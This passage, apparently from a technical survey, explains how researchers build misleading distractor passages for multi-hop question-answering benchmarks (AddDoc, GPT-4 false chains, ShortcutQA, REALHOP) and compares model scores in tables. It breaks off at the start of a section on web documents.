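The rest of the text stays the same, so the invented company is still an Indian multinational that sells information technology services and operates in 46 countries, but its headquarters are now in "Delhi, Maharashtra". The model that Jiang and Bansal tested answered "Mumbai" on the original item and "Delhi" on the edited one.

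AddDoc needs neither crowd workers nor access to the model under test, so a builder can run it on a whole dataset. *Adversarial-MultiHopQA*, available on Hugging Face, contains more than 10,000 examples made with Jiang and Bansal's code.

### Why the answer and the title must both change

The simplest edit would be to copy the document on Tata Consultancy Services and change only the city. The context would then support two chains of reasoning:

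- Sachin Warrier → worked for Tata Consultancy Services → headquarters in Mumbai
- Sachin Warrier → worked for Tata Consultancy Services → headquarters in Delhi

The context would support both chains equally, so "Delhi" would be as good an answer as "Mumbai" and the item would be invalid. Replacing the company's name in the copy breaks the second chain at its middle link. A reader can still learn that some company is headquartered in Delhi, but not that Warrier worked for it.

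Changing only the name would keep the item valid but wouldn't remove the shortcut, because both documents would then give Mumbai. The table shows all four cases.

| Change made in the copy | Answers that fit "headquartered" | Answers that fit the full question |
|---|---|---|
| No copy added | Mumbai | Mumbai |
| Title only | Mumbai | Mumbai |
| Answer only | Mumbai, Delhi | Mumbai, Delhi |
| Answer and title | Mumbai, Delhi | Mumbai |

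Only the last row removes the shortcut and keeps the item valid.

The argument depends on the title naming the bridge entity. Jiang and Bansal found that the title of one of the two supporting documents names it in most examples, and they found no contradictions when they checked finished items by hand. But documents can also be linked by a nickname, a former name or an abbreviation. The original text on Tata Consultancy Services includes the abbreviation "TCS", which is missing from the printed copy. A program that searched only for the full title would leave "TCS" in the copy. That would be harmless here because the text on Warrier uses the full name. If that text said he worked for "TCS", the leftover abbreviation would restore the chain to Delhi.

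*Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a newer dataset built by swapping names in passages, lists the same problem among its limitations: pronouns and abbreviations referring to a replaced name stay unchanged. A builder should therefore collect every form of the bridge entity's name before replacing it.

The rule for choosing the planted answer also has a gap. Its spelling test excludes variants of the gold answer, such as a plural, but not different names for the same thing. "Bombay", the former name of Mumbai, shares only the letters "mba" with it and would pass if it were among the ten nearest words. A model that followed the shortcut to "Bombay" would then name the right city, but exact match would mark it wrong. Checking the planted answer against a list of the gold answer's other names prevents this.

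The random fallback causes a different problem because it ignores the answer's type. For the Mumbai item, Jiang and Bansal give "Rome" as a possible substitute, which would work. For the Schmeichel item, which asks for an award, their example is "defence of the Cathedral", so a reader could dismiss the distractor by type alone. AddSent's fixed list is safer in this respect, but it can also produce a mismatch, such as "Central Park" for a division of a television network.

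### What AddDoc did to models in 2019

For their main test, Jiang and Bansal made four altered copies of each supporting document that contained the answer and inserted them at random places in the context. They compared two kinds of neural network. The *one-hop* model compares the question with the context in a single pass. The *two-hop* model makes two passes and weights the words of the question differently in each, so it can attend first to "father of Kasper Schmeichel" and then to "voted by the IFFHS in 1992". It was also trained to find the bridge entity after the first pass.

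They trained each model with and without *supporting-fact supervision*, in which the model also learns to mark the sentences that contain the evidence. All the models in the table learned from HotpotQA data without altered documents. The scores are exact match.

| Model | Original questions | With AddDoc | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 |
| One-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 |
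| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 12.97 |
| Two-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 46.41 | 32.30 | 14.11 |

The two one-hop models score less than a point apart on the original questions but more than seven points apart on the edited ones, a difference the original benchmark had hidden. Learning to mark evidence encourages a model to use the first supporting document, which a model trained on answers alone can often ignore. The two-hop model, however, scored slightly lower on both sets with the extra supervision. Jiang and Bansal suggest that without the second task the model could specialize in predicting answers, but they did not test this.

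The second pass seems to help even without the training on bridge entities. Without that training, the two-hop model scored 43.31 on the original questions, only a point above the plain one-hop model, and 31.80 on the edited questions, five points above it.

The loss of 15.65 points is roughly what one would expect from a model that relies on the shortcut. In a hand count, Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts in 52% of bridge questions, which make up about 79% of the development set, so about 41% of all questions have one. If the one-hop model did equally well on every kind of question, about 17 of its 42 points came from those 41%. After four copies are added, each with a different planted answer, five candidates fit the cue. A model that chose among them at random would keep a fifth of the 17 points and lose about 14.

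That is close to the actual loss, though the hand count was small and the estimate could be anywhere from about 10 to 18 points. The result is consistent with a model that used the shortcut wherever it could, but a model confused by several near-identical documents might lose as much.

The wrong answers themselves are more direct evidence. When a one-hop model answered a question correctly before the edit but incorrectly afterwards, the new answer included text from an altered copy 96.3% of the time. Not all of these answers consisted of just the planted answer. Some started in one document and ended several documents later, because the model predicts the first and last words separately.

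These models are also outdated. None was built on a pretrained language model, and Bhuiya and colleagues found that AddDoc no longer lowered the scores of the large language models they tested in 2024.

### How the starting point affects the test

AddSent and AddDoc both produce text that resembles the evidence and supports a wrong answer, but a reader has to reject the two kinds of text in different ways.

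For the question about Warrier, AddSent might produce a sentence such as "The company that Sachin Menon worked for as a software engineer is headquartered in Chicago." This sentence shares more words with the question than the real document on Tata Consultancy Services does, so it is likely to mislead a keyword matcher. But it names the wrong man, so a reader can dismiss it without knowing where Warrier worked.

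AddDoc's copy contains no such giveaway. Warrier's name appears in neither the real company document nor the altered one, and the two are identical word for word around the answer. A model can choose between them from the context only by reading the document on Warrier and finding his employer's name, which is the step the shortcut skipped. For multi-hop questions, this is the main reason to start from the supporting document.

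AddDoc can also remove more specific shortcuts, because its copy keeps all the wording around the answer except the replaced names. A cue made of the other words therefore fits both documents. AddSent, by contrast, changes the names and numbers in the question, which are often the cue. AddDoc's weak point is the title, because replacing it can remove a word that the question also contains. The "R. Kelly Schmeichel" version avoids this by keeping the surname.

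For questions about a single paragraph, it makes more sense to build the distractor from the question. These questions have no bridge entity to replace, and they test whether a reader notices that a similar sentence is about something else. AddSent also works when the evidence is worded very differently from the question, where an altered copy of the evidence would mislead few models that rely on matching keywords.

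AddSent's rules can produce ungrammatical sentences, so it needs crowd workers to fix them. AddDoc swaps nouns for other nouns in sentences that people wrote, so the grammar usually stays correct, but the new words may not fit the facts around them.

### The problem with "Delhi, Maharashtra"

Mumbai is the capital of the Indian state of Maharashtra, and Delhi is not in that state. AddDoc replaced the city but left the state, because its rules have no information about how the two are connected. The new title is just as odd, since the Valencia Street Circuit was a motor-racing track in Spain and the copy turns it into an Indian software company.

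Neither error makes the item invalid, since the gold answer is still Mumbai and nothing in the context contradicts it. But both leave a shortcut for a reader who knows some geography, who can discard the altered document as nonsense and so reduce the candidate set from two headquarters to one. The reader can then answer correctly without finding out where Warrier worked.

Any method that substitutes by rule is prone to this flaw, not just AddDoc. *Faithfulness-QA* reports a similar error, in which its program can put a city from outside the United States into the phrase "born in [City], Illinois".

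It is harder to tell whether language models exploit such errors. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the answer in true passages with another name of the same type and gave models only the altered passage as evidence. One passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and the other models they tested often gave their memorized answers too. Larger models did so more than smaller ones from the same family, possibly because they are more sensitive to incoherent text.

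When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a coherent false passage from scratch, the pattern reversed. GPT-4 gave its memorized answer rather than the false one only 8.9% of the time when it was given two such passages and no true one, and 65.4% of the time when it was given one true and one false passage. A context edited with AddDoc resembles the second case because it contains both the true document and the altered one. But Xie and colleagues' passages contradicted each other about the same fact, while AddDoc's two documents are about different companies, so the percentages don't apply directly to AddDoc.

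In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models relied more on memory. But when given a bare false statement about a company's headquarters, the models gave the memorized answer only 7% of the time on average.

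That low figure suggests that a false headquarters alone rarely deters a model. But the figure is limited as evidence about the Tata item, because many of the smaller models had never learned the true facts and so had nothing to compare the false ones with. Also, a bare statement about a headquarters contains no second clue, like "Maharashtra", that could contradict the city.

Models that reason step by step may be more likely to reject such text. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained on invented facts, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models sometimes recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to the old one. They learned these facts in training rather than from a context, so the result is only suggestive here.

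Mixing true and false details can also lower scores. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in documents with fictitious ones and tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once more than half of the names were fictitious, replacing more of them partly restored accuracy. The paper attributes this to the conflict between what a model remembers and the document's claims about names the model still recognizes. AddDoc's copies also mix true and false details, so a model might reject the distractor as implausible, or do worse because the mixture is confusing, and neither effect has anything to do with the shortcut.

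The Tata item is easy to repair. Pune is a large city in Maharashtra, so "Pune, Maharashtra" would be a rival answer without the geographical error. An invented name that suits a software company would replace the racetrack. These changes require knowing that the state depends on the city and that the title has to name a company. A table of word distances doesn't contain that information, so it has to come from a person or from a language model that writes the passage as a whole.

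## Using a language model to write distractors and rewrite passages

By 2024, AddDoc's altered documents no longer misled the models that researchers tested. Bhuiya and colleagues gave three openly available language models the first 2,000 AddDoc examples, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and none of the models lost any F1.

| Model | Original context | With AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
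| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |

Bhuiya and colleagues attribute this to the altered documents being *isolated*, meaning that they contain no reference, such as a shared name, to the other paragraphs. In the item about Sachin Warrier's employer, a reader who starts from Warrier reaches Tata Consultancy Services and has no reason to look at "Valencia Street Circuit Limited". AddDoc cuts these links to keep the gold answer valid.

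The models may also have got these scores because they dismissed "Delhi, Maharashtra" as nonsense or remembered the gold answers. An unchanged score doesn't show that they combined the facts as intended, since they may have relied on a cue that AddDoc leaves in place.

### Connecting the distractor to the question

A distractor can mention the people and places in the question without supporting a rival answer if it changes how they are related. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) used rules to write such distractors in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*. One of their HotpotQA questions asks which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii, with Laysan as the gold answer. Their program inserted a sentence that put "the island of Guangzhou" 808 "l/s southwest" of the same capital. A reader who knows that the capital is Honolulu still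 finds two candidates and has to compare the directions.

With such sentences in the context, the exact-match scores of three reading systems that predate large language models fell by 12.6, 24.7 and 30.3 points. But the sentence makes no sense, because the program replaced nautical miles ("nmi") with what looks like litres per second, and Guangzhou is a city on the Chinese mainland.

A person or a language model can write a connected distractor that makes sense. For the Schmeichel item, it could consist of two invented documents, one stating that Kasper's uncle is Henrik Schmeichel and the other that the IFFHS voted Henrik the World's Best Defender in 1992. A reader who searches for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", or for any relative of Kasper, would then find two awards, and could rule out the wrong one only by distinguishing Kasper's uncle from his father. Linked passages that lead from the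 question to a planted answer form a *false chain*.

### How GPT-4 writes a false chain

Bhuiya and colleagues used GPT-4 in a seven-step procedure to produce false chains from the HotpotQA questions that Tang and colleagues had split into sub-questions. Their worked example is the question of how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games.

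1. **Split the question.** One sub-question asks which arena the Maineiacs played their home games in. The other asks how many people that arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, can seat.
2. **Find a detail to change.** A program analyses the grammar of the sub-question and sets aside the thing it asks for, here "arena". It then picks a word that modifies another noun, here "home" in "home games". Changing the noun itself would often turn the question into nonsense.
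3. **Propose replacements.** If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type. For other words, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words, supplies its ten most probable candidates.
4. **Filter the candidates.** Three thresholds remove synonyms and implausible words. In the example, "playoff" passes and replaces "home".
5. **Blank out the bridge entity.** The sub-question about seating becomes "How many people can [answer] seat?"
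6. **Write two paragraphs.** GPT-4 invents an arena for the playoff games and writes an encyclopedia-style paragraph about it. It then puts the arena's name into the blank, invents a number of seats and writes a paragraph that gives this number. The prompt includes the supporting documents and forbids GPT-4 to contradict them.
7. **Insert the paragraphs.** They replace two of the eight original distractors, so the context still has ten documents.

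In the result, the Maineiacs play their playoff games at the "Maple Leaf Arena", which holds 4,500 spectators.

Bhuiya and colleagues chose the thresholds in step 4 by trial and error. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

| Measure | Keep the candidate if | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
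| Similarity of the old and new question | below 0.991 | Reject questions that mean nearly the same |
| Similarity of the old and new word | below 0.4 | Reject synonyms |
| Probability that RoBERTa gives the new sentence | above 0.001 | Reject implausible sentences |

None of these measures tests whether the old and new descriptions could both fit the same thing.

### Is the Maineiacs item still fair?

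A careful reader could object to this distractor. Hockey teams usually play some of their playoff games at home, so the Maple Leaf Arena may also have hosted Maineiacs home games. If it did, 4,500 is also a defensible answer. The supporting document says that the team played its home games at the Colisée, and a reader who takes this to mean all of them will reject 4,500. But the answer then depends partly on how the reader interprets that sentence, which the question should not test.

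The problem is that a game can be both "home" and "playoff", unlike "home" and "away". A sounder item from Bhuiya and colleagues asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by the company Bally Midway, and the false chain describes the 2003 remake of a 1983 game by Atari. A game that Atari developed doesn't fit the question, yet GPT-4 gave the planted answer, "Jonathan Fields". For every changed detail, a builder should check whether one thing could fit both the old and the new description.

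The Maineiacs item may also still have a shortcut. The supporting document places the Colisée in Lewiston, Maine, so a reader can find the answer by looking for "Lewiston" near a number of seats, without using the document about the team. The printed text about the Maple Leaf Arena doesn't mention Lewiston. An AddDoc copy would have kept "Lewiston" because it starts from the evidence, whereas GPT-4 worked from the altered question.

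Moving the Maple Leaf Arena to Lewiston would remove this shortcut, but it would also make the playoff games there look even more like home games. A better false chain would use a different team, such as an invented basketball team called the Lewiston Pioneers that plays its home games at the Maple Leaf Arena in Lewiston. The town, the phrase "home games" and the number of seats would then all lead to two arenas, and a reader would need the team's name to choose between them.

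### What the false chains did to models

Bhuiya and colleagues discarded the contradictory items they found by hand. They tested four language models, prompted to reason step by step, and Longformer, a smaller model they had trained on HotpotQA. The table gives overall F1, then the loss in whole points under different conditions.

| Model | F1, original → edited | Two paragraphs | Four paragraphs | Linked | Unlinked | Second sub-question only |
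|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 → 33.8 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 → 48.4 | 18 | 25 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 → 53.2 | 12 | 21 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 → 52.7 | 21 | 35 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
| Longformer | 82.1 → 62.2 | 15 | 34 | 18 | 23 | 24 |

GPT-4, which had helped write the distractor paragraphs, had a smaller drop in score. On a separate set of 250 items, its score of 91.1 fell by 7 points with two linked paragraphs and by 14, to 77.0, with four.

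In the "linked" condition, the paragraphs form a complete false chain. In the "unlinked" condition, half of them answer an altered first sub-question and half answer an altered second one, but they come from different chains. For example, one paragraph might place the Maineiacs' playoff games at one arena while another gives the capacity of a different arena. The three open language models' performance dropped more when the paragraphs formed a chain, as the isolation explanation predicts, but GPT-3.5's dropped slightly more when they didn't.

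The last column is closest to AddDoc. Every added paragraph in it answers an altered second sub-question, so nothing leads from the question to the planted answer. The language models' scores still dropped 64% to 79% as much as they did overall, so this missing link can't fully explain why AddDoc failed. Some of the difference may be due to the writing, since GPT-4's paragraphs are coherent and AddDoc's often aren't. The two tests also used different questions and prompts.

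Longformer's performance dropped more in this condition than overall. The paragraphs in this condition most resemble the sentence that holds the answer, so Bhuiya and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that models trained on the benchmark rely more on matching words.

More careful prompting helped only a little. Taking the most common of several answers from Llama-2-13B reduced its drop in score on one group of items from 19.4 points to 16.2.

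Tao and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. On 300 of the items, each with one false chain, the models averaged 87.8% correct. Tao and colleagues don't report scores for the same items without the chains, but the chains can't have lowered that average by more than about 12 points.

The false chains still had an effect when evidence was missing. After Tao and colleagues removed one supporting document, the models failed on 48.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, compared with 16.6% on a different sample of unedited HotpotQA questions. The higher failure rate does not prove that the shortcuts are gone. Half the deletions remove the answer, so a model that uses only the context but can skip the linking document would fail about as often.

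### Rewriting the passage that holds the answer

A builder can also weaken a shortcut by changing the text around the gold answer. *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2023) combined this with an added distractor to create a dataset called ShortcutQA. GPT-4 edited passages from SQuAD and from NewsQA, a benchmark of questions about news articles, with GPT-3.5 as a guide to which edits were most misleading.

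One of their questions asks what year the V&A, a London museum, received the Talbot Hughes collection. In the original passage, the words "when the V&A received the Talbot Hughes collection" come immediately after the gold answer, 1913. The editing has five steps.

1. **Write a distractor.** GPT-4 changes one important detail of the question and answers the new question in a sentence that reuses many of the original words. Here it wrote "In 1998, the V&A received the Picasso collection."
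2. **Lengthen it.** GPT-4 writes a longer version of the sentence and, separately, a follow-up sentence.
3. **Place it.** A program tries each distractor at the beginning and the end of the passage and keeps the most misleading version.
4. **Move the answer away from the cue.** GPT-4 adds words between the answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. In the example, the sentence now ends at 1913, and a sentence of padding separates it from the one that names the Talbot Hughes collection.
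5. **Reduce the word overlap.** GPT-4 rewrites the answer's sentence three times without the question's words, except for names, and the program keeps the most misleading version.

To compare versions, the program estimates GPT-3.5's confidence C from the probabilities of the first three tokens (words or word pieces) of its reply. A version scores C if the reply is wrong and −C if it is right, and the program selects the version with the highest score. Levy and colleagues print these signs reversed, which would select the least misleading version.

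If only the distractor is added, a model that looks for a year next to "the V&A received" finds both 1998 and 1913, and would be right half the time by guessing between them. The edits in steps 4 and 5 move 1913 away from those words, so the same model would find only 1998 and always be wrong.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later chat model, gave a reply containing the gold answer on 81.8% of the original items. This share fell to 72.2% when only the basic distractor was added and to 78.5% when only the answer's sentence was edited. With all the edits, it fell to 58.5%, a drop of 23.3 points, compared with 12.9 points for the two separate drops added together. The fully edited passages also had longer and more carefully selected distractors, so removing the cue may not explain the whole difference.

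Levy and colleagues kept the 490 items that still had the same meaning after editing and tested four models on them. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the gold answer. They preferred this measure because some chat models give long replies that fail exact match.

| Model | SQuAD, original → edited | NewsQA, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the guide | 83.4 → 42.9 | 54.2 → 23.2 |
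| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 → 62.7 | 67.6 → 48.5 |
| GPT-4, the editor | 95.6 → 75.7 | 71.3 → 60.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 86.2 → 72.0 | 38.3 → 34.6 |

GPT-3.5 lost the most points, as expected, because a program selected the edits that misled it most. PaLM 2, a Google model that wasn't used in the editing, also lost points, so the edits don't work only against GPT-3.5. Still, a shared benchmark would be fairer if its creators chose the edits without using any model it will test.

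Levy and colleagues also measured how much rewriting lowers scores when it isn't aimed at a shortcut. They had GPT-4 extend the SQuAD passages and rephrase the sentence with the answer, without instructions about distractors or overlapping words. GPT-4's own F1 was 87.4 on the original passages, 79.2 on these rewrites and 69.8 on ShortcutQA, so ordinary rewriting produced nearly half of the drop. Builders who rewrite the evidence need a similar control, or they may mistake the effect of longer, wordier passages for reliance on a shortcut.

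### Generators from 2025 and 2026

The simplest recent approach gives a language model only the question and asks it for a misleading passage. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven benchmarks in *Lost in the Noise*, and used random documents as a control. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without a distractor, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a passage written for the question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.0, 69.0 and 67.2 in the same three conditions, so the written passages lowered its score only 1.8 points more than random documents did.

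Gemini's loss of 50 points is hard to interpret because some distractors may have contradicted the gold answer. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help solve a problem, but a contradictory passage could pass that filter. By contrast, Bhuiya and colleagues gave GPT-4 the supporting documents and told it not to contradict them.

Other generators build complete false chains. Tao and colleagues tested three models on 300 questions from FalseCoTQA, a 2025 dataset that adds such chains to MuSiQue questions. The models averaged 63.8% correct on these questions and 87.4% on a different, larger sample of ordinary MuSiQue questions.

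*CRiT-QA* also replaces the true chain, using a language model to rewrite the supporting documents of a MuSiQue question around invented names. The model then writes one false chain for each step of the reasoning. Each false chain diverges from the true one at a different step, and its invented answers have the same type as the ones they replace.

The paper reports exact match for two models at each stage.

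| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting documents | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten with invented facts | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| False chains added | 47.7 | 19.3 |

For both models, the invented facts lowered scores by about two to three times as many points as the false chains did. Some of that drop may occur because exact match scoring marks correct replies as wrong when they are worded differently.

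Tao and colleagues' own generator, REALHOP, adds sentences to existing passages instead of writing new ones. In their example, the question is which museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. In the true chain, the son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum. In the false chain, Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is displayed at the West Museum. Both manuscripts are in museums, so a reader has to check the family relationship.

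"Nephew" works better here than "playoff" did in the Maineiacs item, because a nephew is not a son. REALHOP's rule would still allow "playoff", since it requires only that the changed relation not *imply* the required one, and a playoff game need not be a home game. Tao and colleagues therefore add a check for unclear references and unintended correct answers.

REALHOP builds false chains under two sets of rules. A *Strict* chain fails only at the step it targets and matches the question at every later step. For example, if the target is authorship, Hale's son might have *translated* a second manuscript that another museum displays. A *Flexible* chain may fail at a later step instead, so the son might have written a second manuscript that a museum *stores* but does not display. The check rejects this version if it leaves unclear which manuscript the question means.

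REALHOP also gives invented names to the people and things in the true chain and splits some facts in two. For example, a museum catalogue might list *Winter Letters* as entry E7, while another sentence says where entry E7 is on display. To separate the effects of these changes from those of the false chains, Tao and colleagues tested 73 MuSiQue questions in five versions. The six older models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the three newer ones are those from the HotpotQA test above. The last column gives the BNR, the share of supporting-document deletions that made a model stop answering correctly.

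| Version | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, newer models | BNR, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and split facts | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with Flexible chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with Strict chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Adding both kinds of false chain lowered accuracy by 39 points for the older models but only 10 for the newer ones. Yet the BNR of the newer models rose by 33 points. Before the chains were added, these models could often find the answer with a supporting document missing, even though they couldn't have memorized the invented names, but afterward they rarely could. Adding false chains can therefore make a correct answer much better evidence that a model used all the supporting documents, even when accuracy falls only a little.

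On the full set of 790 edited questions, the newer models scored between 68.5% and 83.5%. Between 64% and 70% of their wrong replies exactly matched one of the planted answers.

Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions with contexts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and gave them to 16 models. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and the weakest model 26.1%. The questions have no version without false chains, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from the chains and how much from finding facts in a very long text.

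*CRiT-QA* and REALHOP both change the gold answer, so neither strictly keeps the original answer valid. A builder can still use their approach by first renaming the item and treating the result as the new original, then adding only the false chains. The second row of the REALHOP table is this kind of baseline, and comparing it with the rows below separates the effect of the distractors from that of the new names.

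## Choosing real documents as distractors

Instead of writing a distractor, a benchmark builder can search Wikipedia or the web for a text that fits the same cue as the gold answer but concerns something else. Such a text is fluent and usually true, so a reader can't dismiss it as nonsense, as they could a written distractor that puts a company's headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra". But the builder has to find a text that contains a rival answer and check that this answer isn't also correct.

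### Why word overlap often leaves the shortcut in place

Yang and colleagues picked HotpotQA's distractors with a search that ranks paragraphs by their TF-IDF similarity to the question, counting pairs of adjacent words as terms. TF-IDF gives a term in a document the weight tf × log(N/df), where tf is the number of times the term appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number of those documents that contain it. Two texts are similar if they share terms with high weights, so a rare shared phrase counts for much more than a common one.

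A search for distractors can match the wrong part of a question, as it did for a question about the former name of the bonobo. The question's most distinctive words are the French name of the reserve that protects the animal, "Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala". Min and colleagues print all ten paragraphs of the context, and all eight distractors contain the words "réserve naturelle". They describe places in France, Louisiana and the Caribbean. One mentions tortoises and another mentions goats, but none gives an animal's former name, so a model can still take the shortcut of looking for any animal's former name.

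Most of the words in a multi-hop question often describe the first step of the reasoning, and the question leaves out the name of the bridge entity. Searching with the whole question therefore tends to miss documents that compete with the one containing the answer. TF-IDF also adds up shared terms without requiring any particular combination, so the distractors for the Schmeichel item each match only some of the cue words.

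Some of HotpotQA's distractors contain no text. *StratRAG* (2026), a retrieval dataset derived from HotpotQA, filters out these empty paragraphs and describes their number as "non-trivial". Benchmark builders should remove them before counting an item's distractors.

### Letting a model pick from the search results

Min and colleagues tried to find better distractors automatically. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs with the highest TF-IDF similarity, ran their single-paragraph model on each, and kept the eight that the model rated most likely to contain an answer. Only about 10% of the new distractors overlapped with the original ones. In a second version, they first removed paragraphs about a different type of subject from the supporting documents, such as paragraphs about places when the supporting documents were about people.

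They then tested the model before and after retraining it on distractors chosen in the same way. The scores are F1.

| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on model-picked distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Picked by the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Picked by the model, matching type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The model's recovery after retraining is more informative than its initial drop in score. A single-paragraph model cannot learn to combine facts from two paragraphs, so retraining would have helped it little if the new distractors had removed most of the shortcuts. Instead, it regained about two thirds of the lost points in both versions. Either many of the old cues had survived, or the selection had introduced new ones that the model could learn.

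Adding more documents did not solve the problem either. The model still scored 53.12 with 500 ordinary search results and the two supporting documents. The eight picked paragraphs lowered its score further, but they had an advantage because they were selected against this same model.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) adopted type matching to choose distractors for 2WikiMultiHopQA. It took the top 50 paragraphs by TF-IDF and used the types of the supporting documents to choose eight, or six for questions with four supporting documents. A single-paragraph model scored 55.9 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA. The distractors may explain only part of this gap, because the questions also differ and 31% of the answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA are "yes" or "no".

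A better query helps more directly. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joined the single-step questions that make up each item and deleted the intermediate answers before searching. For the Schmeichel item, the second step would be "What was Peter Schmeichel voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992?" Deleting the name leaves exactly the cue that a distractor has to fit. If the name stayed in, the search would rank other texts about Schmeichel higher, and these are most likely to repeat the gold answer. *MuSiQue* also searched only among paragraphs that support other single-step questions, so that a distractor would not stand out as the wrong kind of text.

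Even so, real distractors were often too weak. Trivedi and colleagues masked the bridge entity in each candidate second step and gave trained models the supporting paragraph with nine retrieved distractors. They kept only the 26.5% of candidates that were hard enough for the models in this form. This suggests that, for many questions, it is easier to find a different question than a strong enough distractor.

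### Measuring how distracting a passage is

If a search returns dozens of candidates, the builder needs a way to rank them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a language model the question q and one irrelevant passage p, and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

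DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and requires only the probability of one reply, so the model doesn't have to generate text. Because a model may answer from memory, Amiraz and colleagues use the score only to compare passages for the same question, where memory should affect all the scores about equally.

They collected candidates with a *dense retriever*, a search program that turns questions and documents into vectors and returns the documents closest to the question. They also built an "answer-skewed" version, which subtracts the vector of the gold answer a from that of the question:

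E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ · E_D(a)

Here E_Q and E_D are the functions that turn questions and documents into vectors, and λ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. The aim is to find text about the question but not about its answer. Of the settings tested, λ = 1 worked best.

For questions where a search finds nothing suitable, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four kinds:

- **Related topic.** For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, the passage gives his son's.
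- **Hypothetical.** The passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different, such as ancient Rome for a question about anniversary gifts.
- **Negation.** The passage mentions a wrong answer but calls it a misconception.
- **Modal statement.** The passage offers a wrong answer as something that may be true.

The ordinary search returned more distracting passages than the answer-skewed one. This may be because a good rival answer resembles the gold answer, so a search that moves away from "Mumbai" may also move away from "Delhi". The strongest single method was the ordinary search followed by a *reranker*, a model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method supplied the most distracting passage, alone or tied, on 52% of questions. Some other method did better on the remaining 48%, so combining retrieved and written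 passages gave the strongest set.

To test whether the score predicts errors, Amiraz and colleagues added one passage to a context that already held the supporting passage. They used Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries, and seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Passages that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. Training on highly distracting passages also made models more robust. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.5% to 82.0%, while training on ordinary search results raised it to 78.7%.

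Amiraz and colleagues conclude that a passage's distracting effect depends largely on the passage itself. However, the rank correlations between models range from 0.47 to 0.76, so the effect can still differ greatly from one model to another. In one of their examples, a passage that calls it a misconception that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* has a distracting effect of 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Ranking passages with a small model could therefore mislead a benchmark builder who wants to test a large one.

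The score also needs adapting for multi-hop questions. For example, a builder might add a real document about another company with its headquarters in Delhi to the item about Sachin Warrier's employer. The document doesn't mention Warrier, so a good model should reply "NO-RESPONSE" to the full question, and the score would be low. But the document would be a useful distractor because it gives the cue "headquartered" a second answer. The builder could instead calculate the score for the last step alone, with the bridge entity removed: "Where does the company have its headquarters?"

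### Whole documents from the web

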